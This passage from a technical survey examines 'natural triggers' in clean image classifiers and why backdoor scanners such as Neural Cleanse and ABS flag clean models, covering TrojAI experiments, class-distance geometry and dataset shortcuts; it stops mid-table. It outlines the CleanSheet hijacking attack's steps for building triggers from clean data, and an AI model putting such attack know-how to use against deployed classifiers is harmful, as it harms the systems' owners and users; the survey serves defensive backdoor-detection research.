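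Clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and the backdoored ones were slightly harder to fool on average. The exception was a group of small and medium patches on the sign with very high ASRs, all on backdoored models. Among the small patches in this group that exceeded 80%, 73% sent images to the attacker's target when the source class was one the attacker had also used. Most of these also looked like the original polygon, so the search had rediscovered the injected trigger. When the source class had no injected trigger, 18% of the patches still led to one of the attacker's targets. Removing every patch that shared a source or target class with an injected trigger eliminated the difference between clean and backdoored models.

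None of the remaining small patches on the sign had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. In total, about 540 attempts, five on each of 108 clean models, failed to match an injected trigger.

The team also tested whether any object in the same place would work as well as the optimized patch. It replaced the patch with solid black, random noise and a traffic sign unfamiliar to the model. When placed in the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than the optimized patch. When placed on the sign, any pattern could cause errors if it covered a large area, and black worked best of the three replacements. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always had an ASR below 10%, though black occasionally did better. The optimized patch had the highest ASR in every comparison.

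*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives similar evidence for photographs. It reports stamping an attacker's trigger on images and showing them to clean ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models. The ASR was close to chance: about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on TinyImageNet (200 classes). This shows only that one particular pattern has no effect, so the paper goes too far in taking it as confirmation that the models have "no inherent backdoor region". Tao and colleagues searched for patches that work on clean CIFAR-10 models from the same two families and found some with an ASR above 90%. An arbitrary pattern is very unlikely to be a natural trigger, so a low ASR for such a pattern is no evidence that a model has no natural triggers.

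From these results, the TrojAI team concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the program's metrics, and that injected triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". The first conclusion is well supported for the eleventh round, in which at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged only one of the 108 clean models. With so few false alarms, the team could not carry out its planned check of whether the clean models with the strongest patches were the ones that detectors flagged. The first conclusion is harder to extend to other rounds, in which detectors misjudged more clean models and the builders used fewer harmless polygons in training. The team also warned that natural vulnerabilities can still reach "concerning" success rates.

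### Why the two results differ

Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the training data, partly because a trigger found on some models often works on others trained on the same images. Traffic signs are simple and standardized, and the TrojAI signs were computer-generated, so a classifier may have had fewer misleading details to learn from them than from photographs.

But clean traffic-sign classifiers can have strong natural triggers. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack called CleanSheet on 79 clean models without looking inside them. They trained substitute models on the same kind of data, searched for one mask and pattern that worked on all the substitutes, and applied it to the targets. The average ASR was about 92% on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs, compared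 with 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100, 95.0% on photographs of house numbers and 70.3% on ImageNet. A search with direct access to each model should do at least as well.

The results for the German signs and the TrojAI signs differ largely because of how much freedom the optimizer had. Ge and colleagues optimized both the mask and the pattern over the whole image. The TrojAI team fixed the patch's position and area in advance and optimized only its content. Tao and colleagues were in between, limiting the size but leaving the shape and position free. Each restriction removes some patterns from the search, so the best remaining pattern cannot be stronger.

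The TrojAI patches were also at a disadvantage because they had to work despite changes in the sign's position and surroundings, followed by weather and other effects. The fixed patches in the survey were applied directly to the finished image, always in the same place. Tao and colleagues' figures suggest how much a fixed position helps. Letting the patch move lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88.31% to 83.58%, and some networks saw drops of more than 20 points.

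The TrojAI models had also been trained in ways that would tend to weaken natural patches. Besides the harmless polygons, many were trained on adversarial examples, to varying degrees. The adversarial examples are unlikely to be the main reason for any weakening. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks that others had trained to resist such examples, and patches within the size limit still had an ASR above 70% on the networks with milder training. The harmless polygons are a more plausible explanation, because they taught clean models to ignore almost exactly the kind of patch that the team later tried. Nobody has repeated the experiment on otherwise identical models trained without the polygons, so the size of their effect is unknown.

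Finally, the teams reported different numbers. Tao and colleagues give the best result over several targets and count a pattern as a natural trigger without setting a minimum ASR. The TrojAI team reported the median and maximum of five attempts, each on one randomly chosen source class out of as many as 130, and compared the results with triggers that work almost 100% of the time. The best universal patch the survey found for the CIFAR-10 version of Inception-v3 has an ASR of 76%, which the survey counts as evidence that natural triggers are common but which would be evidence that they are weaker by the TrojAI team's standard.

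| | Survey of public models | TrojAI patch experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Photographs in 10 or 1,000 classes | Synthetic traffic signs in up to about 130 classes |
| Trigger | 11 kinds, up to the size of the injected version | Patches of set size and position |
| Image effects after stamping | None for fixed patches | Weather and other effects |
| Training on harmless triggers | No | Yes |
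| Target | Chosen in advance | Any class, if consistent |
| Result reported | Highest ASR over several targets | Median and maximum of five attempts |
| Typical result for small patches | 88.31% on average on CIFAR-10 | Below 80% on every clean model |

The two teams' results on strength are closer than they seem. In both, a small natural patch usually succeeds less often than an injected trigger, whose success is near-certain. The gap is 5 to 20 points in the survey and larger on the synthetic signs. A scanner might use this gap, but its search does not normally measure it. Both teams limited the trigger's size and measured its ASR, whereas Neural Cleanse requires an ASR above 99% and measures the size. A natural patch that reaches only 88% therefore needs more pixels before Neural Cleanse accepts it. How many more depends on the model and the class, and neither experiment measured this.

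### Vision transformers and other recent networks

The 40 vision models in the survey were all convolutional, but many newer classifiers are transformers. The TrojAI test set included transformers, though the team pooled the results for the three network designs in the set.

Ready-made patches do very badly on transformers. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches from an existing public collection had an ASR of 0.71% on ViT-B/16 and 0.67% on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that processes the picture in small windows. Adding random noise to the images raised these figures to 5.70% and 10.75%. The patches had not been optimized for either model, so the result resembles the chance-level ASR of an attacker's trigger on a clean network. It shows that transformers resist patches that weren't optimized for them, but they may still have natural triggers of their own.

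Patches made on one network can also work well on another. *Vision Transformers* (2025) took patches made on convolutional networks and tested them on transformers that classify whether a picture shows a person. The transformers missed from 40.04% to more than 99% of the people, depending on how the models had been pre-trained. A transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was at the low end, while its counterpart trained on the usual 1,000 classes missed 66.40%. This test is easier than the survey's because the patch only has to hide the person, not produce a particular wrong class.

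In the broadest recent measurement, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 85 clean models by adding the same slight pattern across the whole of every image. They computed the pattern using CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, without access to the models they were attacking or those models' training data. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

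On CIFAR-10, the pattern worked as well on transformers as on older networks. Across five target classes, the ASR was 96–99% on ViT and 95–98% on Swin. On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target, it was 63.4% on ViT and 40.8% on Swin, compared with 77.2% on ResNets and 85.1% on MobileNet. The Swin figure understates the effect, because "hen" was among the model's five most likely classes for 99.7% of the images. Many ImageNet classes are similar, and the model often scored "rooster" or "partridge" slightly higher than "hen".

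Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognize what the altered pictures contained, which other researchers usually approximate with a distance measure. They showed the pictures to ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial attacks. Even at the strongest setting, the volunteers' accuracy fell by less than 10%, though they judged 32.7% of those pictures abnormal. The sample is small and unusual, but the result supports treating the pattern as a natural trigger. Halving the permitted change made the pattern less effective, lowering the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 71.1%.

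Direct searches for a small patch with a chosen target are rarer. Tao and colleagues trained one vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found a patch that made it classify 80.40% of dogs as cats. That is below the 94.52% average for the best class-pair patches on the convolutional networks, but one pair on one model isn't enough to show that transformers are more resistant. The transformer's patch had recognizable cat features, while the patch they found for a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels.

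## Similar classes, decision boundaries and overfitted searches

The contrast between the transformer's catlike patch and the ResNet-50's random-looking one suggests that natural triggers have different causes. A clean classifier can have a small trigger because two of its classes look almost the same, or because training happened to place the boundary between two classes badly. A scanner that searches with too few images can also report a trigger that hardly works. None of these causes requires a flaw in the training data.

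### Classes that look almost the same

Model 123 from the second TrojAI round is a clean classifier of invented traffic signs. Two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the center. Covering the symbol on one sign with the symbol from the other produces a picture of the other sign, and an accurate model will label it that way. The smallest pattern that changes the label from one class to the other therefore can't be much larger than the symbol. It may need to be slightly larger because the builders shifted and tilted the signs at random, so a fixed pattern can't line up perfectly with all of them.

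When Liu and colleagues scanned this pair with ABS, it found a pattern resembling the target sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored because the pattern was about as small as an injected trigger. The search worked properly, but premise 2 of the scanner's argument, that untouched classes need much larger patterns, was wrong here. Liu and colleagues give two more examples, model 4 from the same round and model 18 from the third, in which ABS again found a pattern like the target's central symbol.

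The octagon pattern may not be a natural trigger under the four conditions. A person who saw the new symbol would probably change the label too, so the pattern fails the human perception stability condition. This does not affect the result of a scanner that only measures size.

A pattern that changes an image's label to a similar class need not look like that class. Liu and colleagues note that hiding strong features of the source class is often enough. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues describe a clean model from the fourth round, number 905, with two signs that differ by a single arrow. For this pair, a leading scanner found a pattern of a few small black dots in the center, equivalent to fully changing about 614 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. Even after they retrained the model to push its classes apart, about 1,320 pixels were enough to change the label from one sign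 to the other. An injected trigger used for comparison took 1,405.

The junco patch described earlier, which worked on 78% of hummingbird photographs, is a less clear-cut case. It sat in a corner of the picture and left the whole hummingbird visible, so it didn't turn the bird into a junco the way the new symbol changes the octagon. The model instead gave more weight to an extra eye and beak. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two birds and expect a hummingbird's features to work on juncos as well. That is plausible, but the 78% figure alone doesn't establish it, because similarity would not be the explanation if the patch worked equally well on photographs of trucks.

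Features of the target class can act as a trigger on images of unrelated classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 model in which nobody had attacked the class "airplane". Neural Cleanse found a pattern that looked like an airplane and made the model classify nearly every image as one.

### How far apart two classes are

Tao and colleagues measure similarity from the model's point of view. They define the class distance from a to b as the size of the smallest trigger that moves images of class a to class b:

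‖a → b‖ = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖,

where x is an image of class a, T is a transformation that makes the model label such images b, and E is the average over images. In practice they estimate it with Neural Cleanse, using 100 images of class a and requiring the pattern to work on 90% of them. They run the search three times and keep the smallest result.

They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes in a clean ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, repeating the measurement with 100 different sets of images. The average distance was 57.48. A few of the pairs show how much it varies:

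| Classes | Distance from first to second | Distance from second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 32 | 38 |
| Frog and bird | 33 | 51 |
| Ship and airplane | 33 | 41 |
| Automobile and truck | 57 | 61 |
| Automobile and deer | 92 | 61 |

Similarity between classes explains some of these figures. Cat to dog is the shortest distance, and the class nearest to automobiles is trucks. But frogs don't look much like birds, and the pattern needed to get a frog classified as "bird" is almost as small as the one needed to get a cat classified as "dog". The distance between two classes also depends on the direction, which similarity alone can't explain.

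The mismatch was larger in a normally trained ImageNet model from a public repository. Tao and colleagues found a pattern equivalent to about 205 changed pixels, or 0.4% of the image, that made the model classify over 90% of turtles as birds. Making it classify dogs as cats took about 353 pixels. The patterns had no features a person would recognize.

### The angle of the boundary

Tao and colleagues attribute such cases to the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes from one class to another. In *DECK* (2022), Tao, Liu and colleagues extend this idea to changes that cover the whole image. Both papers state that class distance is greatest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centers of the two classes. The first presents this as an intuition, and *DECK* calls it provable.

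For a flat boundary the proof is short. Treat each image as a point, and suppose that a trigger shifts every image of a class by the same arrow. Let μₐ and μ_b be the centers of the two classes, and let the boundary between them be w·x = c, where w is an arrow perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest shift that brings the center of class a to the boundary has length |c − w·μₐ| / ‖w‖, and the same formula holds for class b. Since the boundary lies between the centers, the two lengths add up to

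|w·(μ_b − μₐ)| / ‖w‖ = D cos θ,

where D is the distance between the centers and θ is the angle between w and the line that joins them. The sum is largest when θ is zero, which makes the boundary perpendicular to that line. If the centers are 10 units apart, a perpendicular boundary gives a total of 10, while one tilted by 60 degrees gives only 5. Both boundaries may classify every training image correctly, and ordinary training has no term that rewards the larger total.

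The formula separates the two causes of a small trigger. The octagons have a small D, so no boundary can put them far apart. Turtles and birds presumably have a larger D, but the model's boundary lies at a bad angle. When Tao and colleagues retrained an ImageNet model to increase its class distances, turtles ended up farther from birds than dogs were from cats, so the short distance between turtles and birds in the original model was not an unavoidable result of the photographs.

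The geometry is only a rough guide to real patches. Actual boundaries curve, a patch overwrites pixels instead of shifting them, and a trigger has to move most of a class, not just its center. The perpendicular rule also assumes straight-line distance, whereas Neural Cleanse adds up the changes to individual pixels. If the centers differ by 3 in one pixel and by 1 in another, the total distance measured by summed changes is 3.33 for a perpendicular boundary and 4 for a boundary that weights both pixels equally.

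*DECK* reports an example without a patch, in which a change mainly to color tone made a clean ImageNet model classify 96% of the validation images of a fish as a bird. The new tones resembled those in photographs of the target class, and the researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to such low-level features. By their measure, the change was often no larger than the changes made by filters injected into two other models.

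One TrojAI result doesn't fit this account well. Training on adversarial examples tends to increase class distances, so it should make false alarms rarer. But Reese and colleagues found that the clean fourth-round models misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors tended to have had the strongest adversarial training. No other training or design setting clearly distinguished these models from randomly chosen groups of clean models. There were only six of them, and the researchers had not established that they contained natural triggers, so the detectors may have misjudged them for some other reason.

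### Do piecewise linear networks cause natural triggers?

Wang and colleagues, who described triggers as flat slices of the space of images, also propose a reason why networks assign a whole slice to one class. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). If x is positive for every neuron in a layer, the layer only multiplies and adds, so it is linear. They argue that this lets the network form a flat region, or hyperplane, that belongs to the target class, and that a trigger moves images into it.

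Their theorem is that a trigger corresponds to exactly one such hyperplane if it works on every image and no other pattern works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real triggers meet neither condition exactly. The theorem also reveals little about ReLU, because stamped images lie on a flat slice whatever kind of network classifies them.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from backdoored models. In a ResNet18 with an injected trigger, the neurons that carried the backdoor took high positive values only when the trigger was present. A clean ResNet18 did not show this effect, but it was tested with the attacker's trigger, which it had not been trained to respond to. A proper test would find a natural trigger in the clean model and check whether it has the same effect on the neurons.

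Other results in the same paper weaken the case for clean training:

- Injected triggers worked just as well in networks with smooth activation functions, with an ASR of 99.76% to 100%. Wang and colleagues reply that trained networks operate in nearly linear regions anyway. That may be true, but it means that piecewise linear functions are not essential.
- A noisy training method called DP-SGD, which they say bends the boundaries, barely weakened natural triggers. The average ASR went from 87.6% to 87.2% in one CIFAR-10 network and from 71.9% to 63.6% in another. Accuracy also fell to 39% and 53%, so this is not a clean test.
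- Their own training method, designed to break up flat regions, reduced the ASR of injected triggers to about 2% on average but left natural triggers at 31–57%.

Wang and colleagues also expect such flat regions to be rare in clean models. This is hard to reconcile with the survey of public models, where every model had natural triggers. Linearity may well contribute to natural triggers, since Wang and colleagues' method weakened them, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

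### Patterns that fit only a few images

A scanner can run its search only on the clean images its user has. With two or three images, the search can adjust thousands of pixel values until every image changes class, even if the resulting pattern has little effect on other images.

The fourth TrojAI round provided 2–5 example images per class, down from 10–20. Liu and colleagues found that ABS had its highest false positive rate in that round, which they attribute to "bogus" triggers that worked on all the available images. That explanation is reasonable, but the models also had up to 45 classes, compared with 25 in the second round, which gave the scanner over three times as many class pairs in which it could find a bogus trigger.

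Sun and Kolter (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*. They gave several search methods one image at a time and tested the resulting patterns on other images. They used four backdoored models and gave each search the correct target class. Even so, the patterns from Neural Cleanse had an average ASR of 0% on two of the models, 12.2% on the third and 16% on the fourth. Every model had a trigger that worked far better, but the search had found a pattern fitted to a single image.

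Searching with a small sample of images makes clean classes look closer together than they are, because a pattern that has to work on more images generally has to be larger. Using more images reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. When Tao and colleagues doubled the number of images per search from 100 to 200, the average class distance in their CIFAR-10 model rose from 57.48 to 61.31.

The remedy is to keep some images out of the search and measure the ASR on those. As an invented example, suppose that 100 unrelated patterns each work on half of all images of the source class, and that the user has five images. The chance that a particular pattern works on all five is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 96%. A scanner that finds such a pattern will report an ASR of 100%, although the pattern will work on only about 20 of 40 new images. With 20 images in the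 search instead of five, the chance that at least one pattern works on all of them falls to about 1 in 10,000. A real search overfits more easily, because it shapes the pattern to fit the images instead of choosing from a list.

The held-out set must also be large enough. If a pattern works on five fresh images out of five, its true ASR could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20 the lower limit is 86%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to reach 95%. The user can pool images from all the other classes to test a universal trigger, but a class-pair trigger needs images of one source class, and users rarely have many. *UNICORN* (2023), a paper on trigger inversion, uses ten per class by default and calls this "challenging but practical".

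With only one image per class, the user can compare patterns instead. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that computes one pattern for all the images together and another for each image alone. If the model has a backdoor, the patterns for the target class may be very similar because they exploit the same shortcut, while patterns that fit by accident need not resemble each other.

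### Finding the cause of a particular trigger

A user whose scanner has reported a small trigger should first test it on images the search didn't use. If the attack success rate drops sharply, the search has overfitted, and repeating it with other images will probably produce a different pattern. If the rate stays high, overfitting is ruled out, but this isn't evidence that an attacker planted the trigger. The small VGG16 patch from the survey of public models passed this test on the whole ImageNet validation set, although the model had no known backdoor.

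The next step is to compare the pattern with example images of the two classes. If the classes differ in one small detail and the pattern imitates or covers it, their similarity is probably enough to explain the trigger. Liu and colleagues automate this comparison using the network's internal features. Searching in the opposite direction is also useful. Swapping the symbols on two octagons works both ways, so similar classes should usually be close in both directions, as cats and dogs are. If the pattern works equally well when stamped on unrelated classes, it doesn't depend on the similarity of the original pair.

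A pattern that works on fresh images and connects two dissimilar classes may come from a badly angled decision boundary, but these checks can't confirm it, because a misleading feature in the training data or an injected trigger could give the same results. The pattern's size doesn't identify the cause either. Tao and colleagues found that the patterns recovered from three backdoored ImageNet models were about as large as the natural ones in the clean model, including the one that made it classify turtles as birds.

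## Dataset artifacts and shortcuts that act as triggers

A clean model can also have a small trigger because it learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. Grass can be a shortcut for recognizing cows, for example, because it appears in many photographs of them. In their paper on trigger inversion, Tao and colleagues give the example of a face dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A model trained on it may identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person.

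### How correct labels can teach a trigger

Suppose Ann is the only person in a clean dataset who wears a particular pair of glasses. A model that labels everyone wearing them "Ann" makes no mistakes on the training photographs that show the glasses. An attacker could make the glasses a trigger for "Ann" by adding them to photographs of other people and labeling those photographs "Ann". Training uses only the images and their labels, so it makes no difference whether Ann or an attacker put the glasses there.

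A model trained on the clean data can learn this rule but doesn't need it, because Ann's photographs also show her face. It can label them correctly from her face, her glasses or both. The poisoned photographs show other people's faces, so a model trained on them can label them "Ann" only if it gives the glasses more weight than the face. This may be one reason natural triggers tend to have a lower ASR than injected ones.

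A model's reliance on a shortcut also depends on how often the shortcut appears. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark on varying proportions of the images. At about 25%, the watermark changed test accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At higher proportions the effect grew to 50 points, because the model predicted "zebra" whenever the watermark was present and "horse" whenever it was absent. Adding the watermark to a horse image would then almost always have changed the prediction to "zebra", as a backdoor trigger would, even though every training label was correct.

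### Watermarks, bird feeders and graffiti in ImageNet

Real datasets contain similar artifacts. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually near the center, and often a web address or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) discusses a VGG16 from the PyTorch site that uses the watermark to predict "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that the watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes and that every network it tested was sensitive to them. These networks differ in design but learned from the same photographs, so the photographs are the likely cause.

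The most systematic search for ImageNet shortcuts comes from Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a feature spurious if a classifier associates it with a class it merely accompanies, and harmful if the feature alone makes the classifier predict that class. One example is the bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%.

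To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues broke each class's score into parts. A classifier computes this score by multiplying each of its internal features by a weight and adding up the results. The team looked for combinations of these weighted features that varied most among a class's training images. Each combination tends to pick out a group of similar photographs, such as hummingbirds at feeders. For each combination, they also altered a plain gray image to maximize the combination's value. If the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the model confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a harmful feature. One person reviewed ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

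The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but no object of the class. Four ImageNet classifiers all labeled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the models still predicted "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

These examples show that a shortcut can be enough for a prediction, even when an object of another class is visible. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that all four classifiers got wrong. The researchers also compared different photographs instead of adding a feature to one that a model had classified correctly. A bee on a feeder may be small or partly hidden, and the same model might still recognize a large, clear bee with a feeder pasted beside it. The zebra experiment did test adding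 a feature, but the feature was a watermark that researchers had put into the training set. For most of the 322 ImageNet features, it remains uncertain whether a small pasted copy would change the label.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcut features. They measured the chance that a model assigns the class a higher probability on a real example than on a picture showing only the shortcut. A model that always ranks the real example higher scores 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of picture apart scores 0.5.

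| Model | Trained on 1,000-class ImageNet only | Trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The larger dataset has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a model trained on it can learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. This is consistent with the errors coming from the data. But the larger dataset did not eliminate them, and classes such as "flagpole", which models confuse with pictures of U.S. flags, remained strongly affected. Models trained on billions of captioned web images did no better. The test included only photographs that fooled at least two of the same four classifiers, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often shortcuts cause errors.

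### Triggers that work on other models

If natural triggers come from the dataset, one found on a few models should also work on others trained on the same images. In their survey of public models, Tao and colleagues tested this with eight CIFAR-10 models. They used 100 images to optimize four triggers on three of the models, a VGG13, a ResNet18 and a GoogLeNet. Two triggers replaced a limited number of pixels, and the other two changed the image's style. In each pair, one trigger was meant to make the models classify images of every class as cats, and the other was meant to do this only for images of dogs.

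Most of the triggers kept an ASR above 70% on models that were not used in the search. The weakest was the universal style change, which still worked for around half of the images on a ResNet34, a DenseNet169 and an Inception-v3.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause, and suspect that the models had all learned similar misleading low-level features from it. The experiment shows that the models share a weakness, but not that the weakness is an artifact of the dataset. Dogs and cats were among the closest pairs in the class distances described earlier, so a trigger for that pair may work on many models because the animals look alike. A universal trigger for "cat" could likewise use real cat features. The experiment also didn't include models of the same design trained on different photographs, so it can't separate the effect of shared data from that of other things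 the models had in common, such as their convolutional design.

Two follow-up experiments suggest that the network and the training procedure also affect how well triggers work. Tao and colleagues optimized triggers on two VGG networks and found that they worked well on other VGGs, but most did much worse on other designs. The patch that turned dogs into cats was the exception and worked across designs. They also retrained a ResNet18 several times, changing one training setting at a time. Smaller batches lowered the ASR of the original triggers by about 20%, though they still worked on roughly half of the images or more. A different optimizer or learning-rate schedule also weakened some triggers.

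A trigger can also carry over between models trained on different data. The whole-image pattern that Xu and colleagues computed with CLIP worked on models that did not share CLIP's training data. Models can evidently learn some of the same features from different collections of photographs.

### Building a trigger from clean data

CleanSheet, the attack that Ge and colleagues tested on 79 clean models, uses the training data more directly. It builds on the observation that poisoning works because the model learns to associate the trigger's features with the target label, strongly enough to outweigh the object in the picture. Clean photographs of the target class also contain features that the model associates with that label. Extracting those features and adding them to other pictures should therefore work like a trigger, without the attacker altering the training data.

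The attacker doesn't need the target model either, but does need some of its training data or similar images. The method is as follows:

1. The attacker trains several substitute networks of different designs on these images.
2. After each pass through the data, the most accurate network becomes the teacher. The others learn from its probabilities for all the classes as well as from the correct labels, which is meant to reduce overfitting.
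3. A search much like that of Neural Cleanse adjusts one mask and pattern against each substitute in turn, averages the results and repeats.

The average attack success rate was above 90% on every dataset except ImageNet, where it was 70.3% under an easier standard that counts an attack as successful if the target is among the model's five most likely classes. Across the 15 ImageNet models, the target was the most likely class for an average of only about 43% of images, and for 15% on the most resistant model. However, the attacker had photographs from only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

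Access to the training data was not enough by itself. CleanSheet's triggers had an attack success rate of 93–99% on four CIFAR-10 networks, but only 25–53% without the teacher and the step-by-step averaging. An ordinary search on substitute models apparently finds many features specific to individual models, and CleanSheet works better because it searches for features the models share.

The attack also worked when the substitute and target models shared no training images. Ge and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the substitutes on one half and the target on the other, and measured an attack success rate of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100. The triggers therefore don't depend on the target having memorized particular photographs. They could still depend on an artifact of the whole dataset, since both halves would contain it.

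Ge and colleagues offer a different explanation. They distinguish features that belong to a class, such as an elephant's ears and trunk, from incidental ones, such as the background. They designed CleanSheet to capture the first kind, and its triggers do contain some visible features of the target class. If this explanation is right, the attack is good evidence that a model can learn a trigger from clean data, but weaker evidence that flaws in the data are responsible, because a model trained on a perfectly balanced set of elephant photographs would still learn to respond to trunks.

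### Measuring a shortcut without a patch

Reese and colleagues propose a way to measure shortcuts without searching for a pattern. They ask whether a model makes more errors when one attribute of the images changes and the true class stays the same. Let Y be the true class and Z an attribute such as cloud cover, and let M be 1 if the model's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The effect of changing Z from z′ to z for images of class y is

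E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y].

The notation do(Z = z) means setting the attribute to z without changing anything else. Researchers can't repeat a satellite pass with fewer clouds, so Reese and colleagues assume that each attribute is independent of the true class and of all other attributes. Under that assumption, the effect is the difference in error rate between two groups of existing images.

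They then test whether this difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose that the model makes m errors on n images with the first value of the attribute and m′ errors on n′ images with the second. Let p = m/n and p′ = m′/n′ be the two error rates, and let p* = (m + m′)/(n + n′) be the overall rate. The score is

z-score = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)].

Each group must contain at least five errors and five correct predictions. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 airports photographed in winter and 360 of 900 photographed during the rest of the year. The error rates are 20% and 40%, and the score is −3.9. With ten times as many images and the same error rates, the score would be −12.4. A large score therefore means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference itself may be small.

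Reese and colleagues tried this on a vision transformer they had adapted to classify satellite images from the Functional Map of the World, a dataset of over a million images in about 60 classes, such as airports and hospitals. The model's accuracy was 67%. The attributes were cloud cover, month, hour of day and UTM zone (one of 60 north-south strips of the globe). For the hour of day, they tried windows of one to twelve hours starting at every hour, compared images taken inside each window with those taken outside it, and kept the window with the most extreme score for each class.

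For military facilities, the most extreme window was 8:00 to 9:00, with a score of −14.3. By the formula, a negative score should mean that the model made fewer errors in that hour than at other times, which is how the researchers interpreted a similar score for the UTM zones. Choosing the most extreme of 288 windows exaggerates the score, but not enough to explain a value this large. Even after a strict correction for testing every window on all 60 or so classes, a score above about 4.7 or below about −4.7 would be significant at the 5% level.

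The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because it is probably false for satellite images. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong, though common in machine learning, and suggest that it could be checked with enough data. For the same class, the most extreme location score was −15.5, for UTM zones 36 to 40 (30 to 60 degrees east). Many imaging satellites pass over each place in mid-morning local time. If the hours are in universal time, as satellite timestamps usually are, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 would come largely from around 30 degrees east. The hour and location scores may then partly measure the same regional difference, and the hour itself may have little effect.

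The researchers developed the score partly to find out whether shortcuts cause false positives. For future work, they propose taking each model's highest score over all classes and attributes and checking whether scanners more often falsely report models with higher scores as backdoored.

The closest evidence so far involves text classifiers. In the fifth TrojAI round, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged 36 clean models. Half of these models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Reese and colleagues found a similar concentration in the sixth and ninth rounds. They think some datasets may produce more natural vulnerabilities, or the detectors may generalize poorly to models trained on them.

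### Which shortcuts can mislead a patch scanner

A scanner that searches for patches can find a shortcut only if a patch can reproduce it. A patch can reproduce an object, a logo or a texture, but not a property of the whole scene.

| Shortcut | Class it suggests | Can a patch carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Carton | Yes |
| Unusual glasses | The person who wears them | Yes, if the faces are aligned |
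| Soccer field in an aerial photograph | School | Yes |
| Graffiti | Freight car | Yes, as a texture |
| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | Yes, if a small picture of one is enough |
| Cloud cover | Depends on the dataset | Only a small part of it |
| Hour of day | Depends on the dataset | No |

The time of day changes the light and the length of the shadows in an aerial photograph. A square pasted into one corner leaves the shadows elsewhere unchanged. A color filter could imitate some of the change in light, so a scanner that also searches for filters might respond to it.

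Even a shortcut that fits on a patch won't necessarily cause a false alarm, because the patch has to be small and outweigh the object in almost every image. A feeder that makes a model misclassify some bees may fall well short of that. But the scanner isn't limited to realistic feeders, and its search can exaggerate whichever parts the model responds to most, as the search for the toaster patch did.

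In the comparison that Reese and colleagues propose, the scores could fail to predict false positives even if watermarks and logos cause many of them. A model's highest score may come from an attribute such as the hour of day, which no patch can reproduce. And the score counts errors of any kind, whereas a scanner looks for a pattern that leads to one target class. Reese and colleagues also suggest training models on data with varying degrees of a known shortcut, such as soccer fields near schools. That would test patch scanners more directly, because a patch can show a soccer field and the researchers would know which class it should lead to.

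## How many clean models scanners flag

A natural trigger causes a false alarm only if a scanner finds it and reports it as an attack. Liu and colleagues counted such false alarms while developing a filter to remove them. They ran ABS, which begins by testing individual neurons, on the training models from the second, third and fourth TrojAI rounds. Half of these models are clean. The counts before filtering show how many clean models are flagged when a scanner treats every small trigger as planted by an attacker.

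### Raw counts for ABS and Neural Cleanse

ABS runs one search for patches, which can recover polygon triggers, and another for filters that recolor the whole image. The patch search accepts any pattern up to a fixed number of pixels. The filter search adjusts a single layer of weights that transforms the image, and accepts the result if the image still looks similar enough to the original.

| Models | Scanner and search | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged |
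|---|---|---|---|
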